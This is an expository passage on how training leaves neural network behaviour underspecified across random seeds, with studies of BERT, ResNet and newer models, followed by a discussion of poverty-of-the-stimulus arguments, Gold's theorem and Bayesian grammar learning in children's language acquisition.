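The evidence for the simplicity view mostly concerns average accuracy on new inputs that resemble the training data. A model with high average accuracy can still be unpredictable on the inputs its users care about, such as photographs from a new hospital camera. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this problem, which they call underspecification, is common, and that small choices made for convenience often determine which of many equally accurate models the developer gets.

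D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.6 with D = 2 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day, so they fit the early counts equally well. But infections peak at about 1.5 per cent of the population with the first pair of values and about 30 per cent with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

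### Changing only the seed

A neural network has too many weights for anyone to write out the alternatives in this way, so D'Amour and colleagues look for them by experiment:

1. They fix the data, the architecture and the training settings, and train the network many times with different seeds.
2. They confirm that all the copies have nearly the same score on an ordinary test of held-back examples.
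3. They compare the copies on stress tests, which are inputs chosen to probe a behaviour that matters in use.

If the copies differ much more on the stress tests than on the ordinary test, the researchers check whether the ordinary score predicts the stress-test score and whether chance errors could explain the differences. The method is conservative because a few dozen seeds produce only some of the solutions the procedure could return.

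In one application, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, accuracy averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted images. Two copies disagreed on about 51 per cent of the photographs in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied positions and settings, compared with 25 per cent of ordinary test images of the same kinds of object. Larger models with far more pretraining were more accurate, but their accuracy also varied much more between copies on some corrupted images than on the ordinary test.

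The researchers also studied gender stereotypes in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They pretrained five copies and fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 resulting models correlated well with human ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90. In the stress test, each model rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The researchers then correlated the difference between the two ratings with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. This correlation was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others, so some relied on the stereotype far more than others.

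A more familiar failure affects every copy in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks did predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any copy trained for maximum accuracy would use them. A developer can find this fault by testing one copy, and has to change the data or the training objective to remove it. With underspecification, a developer learns little about the next copy from testing one. But the training procedure can already produce better-behaved models with the same ordinary accuracy, so selecting them need not make the model worse at its main task.

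The two failures can occur together. All 50 image classifiers lost most of their accuracy on pixelated images, and that shared drop of 56 points is far larger than the differences between copies. Underspecification explains only those differences. It describes the gender results better, since the main finding there is the variation between copies.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found an even wider spread. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for which the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer.

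Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on held-back MNLI pairs. McCoy and colleagues also tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that distinguishes models that use grammatical structure from those that use shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. The table gives results for five kinds of pair on which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

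| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists | The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised | The author saw the judge | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge | The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% |
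| The student was stopped by the doctor | The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

McCoy and colleagues think that many different weight settings fit the training data about equally well, so the seed determines which one a run reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports this by grouping the copies according to whether a path of low error connects their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that this grouping matched the division between copies that did relatively well on the shortcut pairs and copies that failed badly. The two groups therefore seem to have found separate solutions, rather than stopping at different points on the way to the same one. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment and found that the pretraining seed also affects the result.

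### Seed variation in current models

Both studies are dated because they used BERT, which is far smaller than current language models and works differently. Few researchers can afford to train a large model many times, so the recent evidence comes from small models, fine-tuning, or only a few seeds.

The closest recent parallel is *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026), which fine-tuned a speech recogniser built on a two-billion-parameter language model. It trained six copies on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, each with a different random seed. On held-back audiobooks, the percentage of words the copies got wrong varied by only 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a set of recordings from a different source, it varied by 8.57 points, and the copy with the fewest errors on audiobooks had the most. All the copies started from identical weights, so the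 seed could affect only dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and the order of the data. Most of the variation in the main fairness measure remained when the researchers turned dropout off.

Error rates for Black speakers, the group with the most errors, varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds. A larger and more varied training set of 960 hours reduced the effect of the seed on most measures of unequal treatment but did not remove it. In a test with three seeds and a language model four times as large, the spread was 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

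Other studies find much less variation. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined fifty pretraining runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and found mostly consistent behaviour, with a few outliers. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics problems with three seeds. Although the training data covered only mathematics, by the end of training the standard deviations across seeds were below two percentage points on tests of mathematics, coding, instruction-following and truthfulness. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average scores of three seeds of a three-billion-parameter model were within 0.5 points, although their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6.

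These results count against the idea that every untested behaviour of a large model varies widely. However, if one run in five behaved differently, a sample of three runs would miss it about half the time. Averages can also hide disagreement on individual questions. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned an older model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds. Accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions barely changed between seeds, but two copies still disagreed on about one question in nineteen.

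Not every difference between seeds is underspecification. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two of three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model scored about 76 per cent and the third scored 68.7 per cent. A developer would see this gap on the benchmark and could discard the bad run. Underspecification is harder to deal with because it doesn't show up in the ordinary score.

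Larger models sometimes learn a skill more reliably. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on additions of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, some runs handled the longer sums well and others failed, with few in between. The researchers then gave the final layers of two pretrained Qwen2.5 models new random weights 80 times and continued training. When multiple-choice questions made up a tenth of the training data, copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into those that could answer in the required format and those that could not, while all copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded. With fewer such questions, copies of the larger model split in the same way. The larger model needed fewer examples to learn reliably, but when it had too few, its success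 still depended on the seed.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, saw a similar trend in ten runs at each of five model sizes. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. This is good evidence that larger models learn a common skill more reliably, but weaker evidence about cases where two different behaviours would both count as success on the training data.

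### Equal loss, different behaviour

Seed experiments show which solutions training happens to reach. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ask what a language model's loss can determine even with unlimited data. The loss measures how well the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Let p(x) be the true probability of a text x and q(x) the probability the model gives it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

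KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

The expected loss equals this divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the model. Each text counts in proportion to p(x), so a text that never occurs contributes nothing. Two models can therefore both have zero divergence and still respond differently to a prompt that never occurs in the data. Reizinger and colleagues call such models non-identifiable, because even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine which one is right.

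The first example is an artificial language in which every text is a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's, such as ab or aaabbb. Its texts obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) uses the prompt bbaab, which already breaks the second rule, so no text in the language begins this way. One model might add an a and stop, which leaves three of each letter and keeps the first rule. Another might add a b and stop, which breaks the first rule too. If the two models agree on every prompt the language allows, their losses are identical.

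Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on this language with 20 seeds and tested them on prompts that broke the rules. On average, the transformers kept the numbers equal in 44 per cent of cases, and individual runs ranged from 34 to 63 per cent. The researchers then trained two more groups with extra examples that taught one group to keep the first rule on such prompts and the other to break it.

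| Training | Loss on held-back texts | Prompts on which the first rule holds |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.0215 | 44% |
| extra examples that keep the rule | 0.0199 | 83% |
| extra examples that break the rule | 0.0223 | 0% |

The networks' losses are almost the same, so a good loss is compatible with very different behaviour. Ordinary training would not necessarily reach either extreme, since it took extra examples to push the networks that far. The ordinary runs covered only part of the possible range, so their inductive biases narrowed the behaviour somewhat, but not enough to predict the response to a particular prompt.

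The second example concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Here every prompt has some chance of occurring, but long lists of examples are very rare. Reizinger and colleagues start with a model that predicts perfectly and learns in context. They construct a second model that is identical except after n examples and a new question, where it gives the second-best answer slightly more probability than the best one. Under their assumptions about how the text arises, the divergence between the two models is at most

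log [2 / (1 − δ)] × c^n,

where δ is the small difference in probability between the two answers and c is a number below 1 that limits how often text continues in the format of a prompt. If c is 0.5, n is 20 and δ is close to zero, the bound is less than one millionth. The second model would have an almost perfect loss and fail on every prompt of this form.

The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training would produce it. The second model needs all the mechanisms of the first plus an exception for prompts, so a simplicity bias should make it unlikely. The argument is stronger when the alternative behaviour is about as simple as the intended one.

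The third example is fine-tuning, which can make two models behave differently even if they computed exactly the same function beforehand. Suppose two networks each have weights u and v and output u × v × x. The first has u = 2 and v = 3, and the second has u = 6 and v = 1, so both output 6x. A small gradient step changes the product uv by an amount proportional to u² + v², which is 13 for the first network and 37 for the second. The same new training example therefore changes the second network's output almost three times as much.

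*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 278 pretraining runs that differ only in their seed. Among runs with final losses within a 5 per cent band, generalisation after fine-tuning varied 7.2-fold. Only 15 of the 278 runs were in the top two categories for generalisation, and the 27 runs with the lowest pretraining loss included just two of them, about what chance would give. Accuracy on ordinary examples of the fine-tuning task also predicted generalisation poorly. For most runs, changing the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed, so a developer who fine-tunes a single pretrained model many times could miss most of the variation.

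### When every run takes the same shortcut

When seeds disagree, a developer can at least tell that something is undetermined, but in the last row of the BERT table, training narrowed all the runs almost completely to the same wrong answer. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The student was stopped by the doctor", even the best of the 100 copies was right only 4 per cent of the time.

Word order may explain why the passive pairs differ from the other four kinds. "The student stopped the doctor" keeps the main words in the same order as the passive sentence, whereas the order changes in the other four kinds. A model that tracked word order and ignored grammar could get some of those four right and would still fail on passives. The copies may therefore share a rule such as "answer 'implies' if the words recur in the same order" and differ in what they do when the order changes. This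 also fits their average score of 5 per cent on another group of HANS pairs, in which the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of words from the first but does not follow from it. McCoy and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that works on the training data but that its designer did not intend. A rule about shared words needs no analysis of grammatical structure, so a simplicity bias could favour it over the intended rule. That would explain why the copies agree, although the experiment did not measure the complexity of either rule. Some reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards, have similarly pursued a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

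McCoy and colleagues suggest that stronger inductive biases would make the copies more consistent. The copies are already consistent on passives, so a stronger bias would help there only if it favoured the right rule. They also suggest training on more kinds of sentence, which is safer because passive counterexamples would directly rule out the shortcut.

### The reply from the simplicity view

A defender of the simplicity view can accept these results and still hold that the narrowing is very strong. The ordinary MNLI test has 9,815 pairs with three possible labels each, which allows about 10^4,683 different sets of answers. The training data contained none of these pairs, so it is consistent with every set of answers. Two copies of BERT agreed on 93.1 per cent of the pairs on average, and so disagreed on about 677. Only about 10^1,270 sets of answers are that close to a given copy's, or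 roughly one in 10^3,400. Two copies that treat "The lawyer visited the doctor" in opposite ways are therefore still almost the same function on ordinary inputs.

Some of the variation between training runs on ordinary tests also comes from which questions the test happens to contain. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. Error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For the larger version the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation reflected real differences between the trained models.

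More recent evidence also suggests that narrowing is strongest where data are plentiful. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models agreed more closely on frequent tokens than on rare ones. After diverging earlier in training, larger models became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones did not.

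The simplicity view also predicts some disagreement between solutions, because several can remain probable under the posterior P(f|S). In this account, underspecification is the spread of that posterior.

Even on this reply, narrowing most of a function need not settle the part that someone wants to predict. Rare inputs have little weight in an average, so the average barely limits what a model does with them. Ebtekar and colleagues' guarantee has the same gap. Mingard and colleagues can accept this without giving up their main claim, but to predict a specific behaviour they would also need to show that the prior strongly favours one answer on the relevant disambiguating test.

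## The view that learners need innate constraints, argued from children's language

The hundred copies of BERT often gave different answers on sentences that their training had left open, and on the passive pairs they gave the same wrong answers. Children learning their first language seem to do much better. They hear different sentences from one another but end up with much the same grammar as everyone around them. Many linguists think they agree even on points of grammar that nothing they heard could have settled. Noam Chomsky concluded that children start with innate constraints on what a grammar can be. His best-known example, which he first used in 1965, is how English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question.

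### Two rules for forming a question

English speakers turn "The man is happy" into a question by moving "is" to the front. Linguists call "is", "can", "has" and similar words auxiliaries. At least two rules describe the move:

- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence to the front.
- The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause to the front.

The linear rule uses only word order, while the hierarchical rule uses phrase structure, the way words group into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. In "The man who is tall is happy", the first five words form one noun phrase, the subject of the sentence. The first "is" belongs to the relative clause "who is tall" inside that phrase, and the second belongs to the main clause.

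| Statement | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| The man is happy | Is the man happy? | Is the man happy? |
| The tall man can sing | Can the tall man sing? | Can the tall man sing? |
| The man who is tall is happy | Is the man who is tall happy? | Is the man who tall is happy? |

Only the last statement distinguishes the two rules, and English speakers accept the hierarchical rule's answer and reject the other. Many more rules fit the simple cases. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, list several, including one that moves the last auxiliary and one that moves the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. The prime-number rule works for "The man is happy" because "is" is the third word.

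In 1987, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested this by giving children aged from three years two months to five years eleven months instructions such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". The instruction contains both auxiliaries in their original places, so the child has to choose which one to move. Legate and Yang report that no child produced the question that the linear rule gives, "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?"

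### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky called his reasoning the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, where the stimulus is the language a child hears. Applied to questions, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Children come to use the hierarchical rule.
2. The sentences they hear are also consistent with other rules, such as the linear one.
3. Nothing else in their experience tells them which rule is right.
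4. Therefore something in the child selects the hierarchical rule.

The third premise is mainly about correction. If a parent told a child that "Is the man who tall is happy?" is wrong, the child could rule out the linear rule. But parents seldom correct grammar explicitly, and children seem to ignore the corrections they get, according to research Pearl reviews in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*. Parents do often repeat a child's sentence in a corrected form. If a child says "I saw this penguin did what", the parent may answer "Right, you saw what this penguin did". This helps only if the child realises that the parent's version replaces the child's own and isn't another way to say the same thing.

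Some linguists use the term universal grammar for everything innate that language learning requires, and others use it only for the part that is specific to language. *Simplicity and the form of grammars* (Chomsky, 2021) divides universal grammar into a class of possible languages and a procedure that selects a grammar from that class when the child has heard some sentences. The class is a hard constraint because a child cannot learn a language outside it. The selection procedure can work as a soft constraint by ranking the grammars that remain.

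It follows that the child has a bias before learning this rule, but not that the bias is innate. Pearl points out that the child could have acquired it from earlier experience, for instance by learning that other English rules depend on phrase structure. But that earlier learning also needed a bias. Far enough back, there must be something the child was born with, because a kitten in the same house hears the same sentences and learns no English. The innate part might therefore be quite different from the rule it helps the child learn.

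### What Gold's theorem adds

The question example concerns one rule in one language. Learnability theory, a branch of mathematics, studies which collections of languages any learner could learn from examples. E. Mark Gold published one of its central results in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967).

Gold treats a language as a set of strings. A learner hears strings from one language, in any order and possibly with repetitions, and every string in the language turns up eventually. After each string, the learner guesses which language it is hearing. It succeeds if it eventually guesses the right one and never changes its guess after that. To learn a collection of languages, a single learner has to succeed on every language in it, whatever the order of the strings.

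Suppose the language L1 contains only the string a, L2 contains a and aa, L3 contains a, aa and aaa, and so on. The collection also includes L∞, which contains every string of a's. No learner can learn this whole collection. If someone claimed to have one, we could defeat it like this:

1. We repeat a until the learner names L1. It has to do so eventually, because if the language really is L1, it will never hear anything else.
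2. We repeat aa until it names L2, which it has to do for the same reason.
3. We continue with aaa, then aaaa, and so on for ever.

If the language is L∞, the learner eventually hears every string of a's but keeps changing its answer. A bolder learner might guess L∞ after hearing ten different strings. If the language was L10, that guess would be wrong, and no later string would reveal the mistake.

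Gold proved that the same thing happens with any collection that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. The languages that ordinary phrase-structure grammars can describe form such a collection. But the problem disappears if we remove L∞ from the example, because the learner can then always name the smallest language that contains everything it has heard. It also disappears if someone tells the learner which strings are not in the language.

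Without correction, whether a learner can succeed depends on which alternatives it considers. The main danger is a hypothesis that allows everything the right one allows and more. For example, a child might think that any auxiliary may move to the front when forming a question. "Is the man who is tall happy?" refutes the linear rule, but it and every other correct question are consistent with this permissive rule. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, credit this point to the linguist Robert Freidin and set it aside.

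Gold's theorem falls well short of proving that children need innate knowledge of grammar, though some writers have taken it as proof. It requires the learner to succeed even when someone arranges the examples to mislead it, as we did above. Pearl considers this the main reason the theorem doesn't apply to children. The theorem also leaves out how often each string occurs. If we draw 50 strings evenly at random from L4, the chance that none of them is aaaa is less than one in a million. A learner that has heard 50 strings, none longer than aaa, therefore has good evidence for L3 over L4.

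The same reasoning works against the permissive question rule. If speakers could move either of two auxiliaries and chose evenly between them, the chance of ten questions in a row having the main-clause auxiliary in front would be about one in a thousand. Pearl describes supporting results by Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin, in which learners with limited time and noisy examples can get close enough to the right language if they treat very improbable sentences as ungrammatical. Treating them this way is itself a bias, but it isn't specific to grammar.

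### Three conclusions of different strength

Ramsey and Stich (1990), in *Connectionism and Three Levels of Nativism*, distinguish three conclusions that people draw from the poverty of the stimulus. Each conclusion in the table needs more support than the one before it.

| Conclusion | What it claims | What it needs besides premises 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal nativism | Children have an innate learning mechanism with a strong bias towards some grammars | The bias does not come entirely from earlier learning |
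| Anti-empiricism | The bias is of a kind that empiricists cannot accept | General methods, including a preference for simplicity, would not select the right grammar |
| Rationalism | The bias consists of innate information about language | No other explanation of the child's success is as good |

Minimal nativism is close to Mitchell's argument that every learner needs a bias. Empiricists, who hold that knowledge comes from experience, can accept minimal nativism. Ramsey and Stich quote the empiricist philosopher W. V. Quine, who said that someone with his views is "cheerfully up to his neck" in innate learning mechanisms.

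Ramsey and Stich reconstruct Chomsky's argument against empiricism, in which a competent scientist receives the sentences that a child hears and has to find the grammar behind them. She may analyse the data in any way, invent any hypothesis and prefer simple ones, but she may not learn the language as an ordinary speaker would, because her own sense of what sounds right would then give her evidence that the child lacks. She is at least as capable as any learner that empiricists propose, so if she cannot find the grammar that the child learns, the empiricist account fails.

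The learner can think of the right grammar, but also of many wrong ones. To show that she couldn't tell which is right, a linguist has to produce two grammars that are about equally simple, agree on the sentences children are likely to hear, and disagree elsewhere. Ramsey and Stich take an example from Norbert Hornstein and David Lightfoot: "She told me three funny stories, but I didn't like the one about Max." English speakers can take "one" to mean "story" or "funny story". A rival grammar that is about as simple allows only "story", and Hornstein and Lightfoot think it very unlikely that every child hears evidence against it.

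Rationalists go further and propose a specific bias, innate knowledge of what human languages have in common. If all human languages share certain properties, a child born knowing them would have far fewer grammars to consider. This argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it weakens if someone finds a general learning method that can also explain how children learn language.

Ramsey and Stich's distinctions matter because a defender can easily establish the first conclusion and then claim the third. Children agree on the hierarchical rule even though what they hear is ambiguous, which is evidence that they have a strong bias. It does not show whether that bias concerns grammar, simplicity, or how children interpret meaning.

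### Whether children hear the decisive sentences

Pullum and Scholz challenge the second premise. They do not claim that nativism is false, only that linguists have not done the work needed to support this argument for it. In their view, a convincing case has five parts:

1. an exact description of what the child learns;
2. a description of the sentences that would be decisive evidence for it;
3. a reason to think that nobody could learn it from experience without such sentences;
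4. evidence that children do not hear them;
5. evidence that children do learn it.

For question formation, Pullum and Scholz concentrate on the fourth part. Chomsky had claimed that a person could go through much or all of life without hearing a decisive question. They found decisive questions in every collection of text or speech they searched. In articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, the fifteenth question was decisive: "How fundamental are the changes these events portend?" They also found examples in television scripts and in speech to a two-year-old called Nina, such as "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" For Nina's example, the linear rule would move "was" from the relative clause.

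Pullum and Scholz then estimate how many such questions a child hears. In an American study, even children in the families that spoke to them least had heard about 10 million words by age three. At four words per utterance, this is 2.5 million utterances, of which about 30 per cent, or 750,000, are questions. They estimate that at least 1 per cent of these questions are decisive, which gives at least 7,500. If this figure is ten times too high, the child still hears 750.

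Pullum and Scholz test the "one" example in a similar way, using a version by the linguist C. L. Baker. In *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Lady Bracknell cannot recall a general's Christian name but has no doubt that "he had one". She knows his surname, so "one" has to mean "Christian name" and not just "name". They also found sentences of this kind almost immediately in a newspaper and a television soap opera. They see a problem for anyone who insists that such sentences are extremely rare. An adult who had learned the wrong rule would then hardly ever reveal it, so we could not be sure that everyone has learned the right one. Crain and Nakayama's experiment largely answers this objection in the case of question formation.

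Legate and Yang reply that decisive sentences must be frequent enough to teach the rule, and that finding some does not show that they are. They searched all the recordings of Nina and those of another child, Adam.

| Child | Sentences | Questions | Decisive yes-or-no questions | Decisive questions with words such as "where" or "what" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 46,499 | 20,651 | 0 | 14 |
| Adam | 20,372 | 8,889 | 0 | 4 |

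To judge whether this is enough, they compare it with the evidence for something else that children learn at about the same age. English-speaking children often leave out the subject of a sentence until they are about three. Linguists have argued that children learn to include it from sentences such as "There is a dog", where "there" seems only to fill the subject's place. In a sample of 11,214 adult sentences, 140 (about 1.2 per cent) were of this kind. Nina's fourteen decisive questions make up 0.03 per cent of the sentences in her recordings, one fortieth of that share.

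The two sides' numbers are closer than they seem. Fourteen out of 20,651 questions is about 0.07 per cent. At that rate, a child who hears Pullum and Scholz's 750,000 questions by the age of three hears about 500 decisive ones, or about 340 at Adam's rate. These figures are far below 7,500 but not far below Pullum and Scholz's cautious figure of 750. The main disagreement is therefore whether a few hundred examples over three years would be enough.

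Some of those examples may also teach a child less than they appear to. Legate and Yang suggest that in a question such as "What's that you're drawing?", a child could take "what" as the subject, in which case no auxiliary has moved. Six of Nina's fourteen questions begin with "Where's", which a young child might treat as a single word.

The comparison with missing subjects also has a weakness, since it assumes that learning about them is as hard as learning the hierarchical rule. Later work by Yang adds more cases, and Pearl reports that the informative sentences in these cases make up between 0.2 and 25 per cent of what children hear. Children generally learn earlier where the percentage is higher. Decisive questions make up well under 0.2 per cent. If children can learn the hierarchical rule only from these questions, they learn it surprisingly early.

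### How a preference for compact grammars could select phrase structure

Pullum and Scholz chose not to challenge the assumption that a child needs decisive questions to learn the rule. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) drop that assumption in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*. Their computer model learns about phrase structure from all the sentences a child hears, most of which are not decisive questions. The model receives each sentence as a sequence of word categories, such as determiner, noun, verb for "the kitty slept". It then compares several kinds of grammar, some with phrase structure and some without.

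The comparison uses Bayes' rule. For a grammar G and the sentences D,

P(G|D) ∝ P(D|G) × P(G).

The prior P(G) is higher for compact grammars. The likelihood P(D|G), which measures fit, is the probability the grammar gives to the sentences heard. In the lamp example the likelihood was always 1 or 0, but here it can fall in between. A grammar that allows many sentences spreads its probability among them, so it fits less well than one that allows only the kinds of sentence people say.

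A small invented language shows how the two terms work against each other. Every sentence has a noun phrase (NP), a verb (V) and another noun phrase. There are four kinds of noun phrase, which combine nouns (N), determiners such as "the" (Det), adjectives (Adj) and relative clauses with "who". A phrase-structure grammar for this language has five rules:

- S → NP V NP
- NP → N
- NP → Det N
- NP → Det Adj N
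- NP → Det N who V

These rules contain 18 symbols and allow 4 × 4 = 16 sentence patterns. A grammar without phrase structure could list the 16 patterns, but the list would contain 96 symbols. Both grammars allow exactly the same patterns and can give each one a probability of 1/16, so they fit the data equally well and differ only in their prior probability. If each symbol takes three bits to encode and each extra bit halves the prior, the phrase-structure grammar is 2^234 times as probable.

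A third grammar could be even shorter by allowing any categories in any order, but it would fit the data badly. If it picks each word's category from the five available with equal probability, a five-word sentence such as "The dog chased the cat" has a probability of at most 1/3,125, compared with 1/16 under the phrase-structure grammar. After ten such sentences, the phrase-structure grammar fits better by a factor of about 10^23.

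With very little data, the list is the better choice. If the learner has heard only the patterns N V N and Det N V N, a list of them takes 7 symbols and gives each a probability of 1/2. The phrase-structure grammar takes 9 symbols and gives each only 1/4, because it also allows two patterns that nobody has used yet. Phrase structure becomes worthwhile when the learner has heard sentences varied enough that the same kinds of phrase recur in different positions.

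When Perfors and colleagues gave the model sentences like those children hear, it selected a grammar with phrase structure. Such a grammar treats "the man who is tall" as a noun phrase, so it can use it wherever it uses "the man". If it allows "Is the man happy?", it also allows "Is the man who is tall happy?", even if the learner has never heard a question like the second. The grammar would need extra rules to produce "Is the man who tall is happy?", and no sentence in the input supports them.

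The model is most relevant to anti-empiricism. Legate and Yang say that the linear rule arguably takes less mental computation than the hierarchical one, so a scientist who preferred simple rules might choose the wrong one. Perfors and colleagues instead measure the simplicity of the whole grammar, and by that measure a preference for simplicity favours phrase structure. Learners still need a strong bias, which is consistent with minimal nativism, but in this example the bias could be a general preference for compact descriptions that fit the data.

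An earlier model shows that not every general method works. In 2005, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen built a learner that tracked only how often sequences of two or three words occurred, and it distinguished correct questions from incorrect ones. Xuân-Nga Kam and colleagues later tested it on a wider range of questions, and it failed. Pearl describes the original success as a lucky match between the training sentences and the test.

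### Nativist replies

Robert Berwick, Paul Pietroski, Beracah Yankama and Chomsky responded to the Perfors model in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (2011). They argue that it does not explain why children's rules use phrase structure, which is what the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument was about. A learner could know that sentences have phrase structure and still form questions by moving the first auxiliary. The model's grammars also contain no rule that connects a statement to the corresponding question.

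They also argue that a theory has to explain what sentences mean as well as which word sequences are acceptable. For example, "Can eagles that fly eat?" could in principle come from either of two statements:

- Eagles that fly can eat.
- Eagles that can fly eat.

Moving "can" to the front produces the same question in both cases, yet English speakers understand it only as a question about whether the eagles can eat. A learner that judges sequences of word categories cannot explain this, because the sequence is acceptable under either interpretation.

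This is a good objection to treating the Perfors model as a full account of question formation, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that a general bias can find phrase structure in ordinary speech, which many people had doubted. Some later models do include meaning. Pearl describes one by Omri Abend and colleagues that learned grammar and meaning together from a few thousand sentences spoken to a child. But its designers gave it building blocks that already depended on phrase structure, so it cannot show that a child could do without them. Hartmut Fitz and Franklin Chang built a network that learned to produce the right questions from their meanings, but the meanings they gave it were already hierarchical.

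Another reply concerns the measure of simplicity. Chomsky argues that counting symbols tells us little until we have chosen a notation, and that the choice of notation is a hypothesis about language. He gives an example with two pairs of rules:

- X → YWB and X → YW
- X → BWY and X → YW

Each pair has seven symbols. In the first pair, B is optional, as elements in languages often are. An English verb phrase, for example, can be "read the book in the library" or just "read the book". The second pair expresses no such pattern. If the notation puts optional elements in brackets, the first pair shrinks to X → YW(B), with four symbols, and the second stays at seven. The preference for short grammars then favours the natural pattern, but only because the notation already reflects a fact about human language.

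Chomsky's point also applies to the Perfors model, though he does not discuss it there. The researchers chose which kinds of grammar the model could consider and how to write them down. Pearl leaves open whether a child would need innate knowledge of language to construct such a set of alternatives. But a notation for phrases inside phrases can also describe plans, music and many other things, so it need not be specific to language. The reply shows that "a general preference for simplicity" is an incomplete explanation, but not that the missing part must be linguistic knowledge.

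Chomsky's account of the innate part has also become much simpler. Earlier versions of universal grammar had many principles, along with parameters that the child had to set for each language. In more recent versions, sentences are built with a single operation, merge, which combines two elements into a set. A set has no first or last member, and on this account word order enters only when a speaker turns the structure into sound or signs. A rule about the first auxiliary therefore cannot be stated at the stage where sentences are built, so the linear rule is excluded by a hard constraint. Chomsky prefers a simple system partly because he thinks the language faculty appeared quite suddenly in evolution. He also maintains that studies of young children have shown that the evidence available to them is even sparser than linguists once assumed.

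### How to tell whether a case is real

Much of the disagreement comes from people describing the child's task differently. Pearl therefore asks anyone who claims a case of stimulus poverty to specify the correct hypothesis, the alternatives the child considers, the available data and how the child can use that data. Whether the claim holds may depend on these details. In the question example, the child lacks evidence if only decisive questions count, but may have plenty if every sentence counts.

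One way to test whether children need an innate constraint is to give the task to an ideal learner, a model that extracts everything it can from realistic data. If even this learner fails, children would probably fail too unless they had some further bias. This inference holds only if the researcher has described the task correctly. Pearl encountered this problem when she modelled how children learn which syllables to stress in English words. Every version of her model failed, including an ideal one, because the hypothesis assumed to be correct did not fit the data best. Later versions did better when they learned only from the parts of the input that seemed most reliable.

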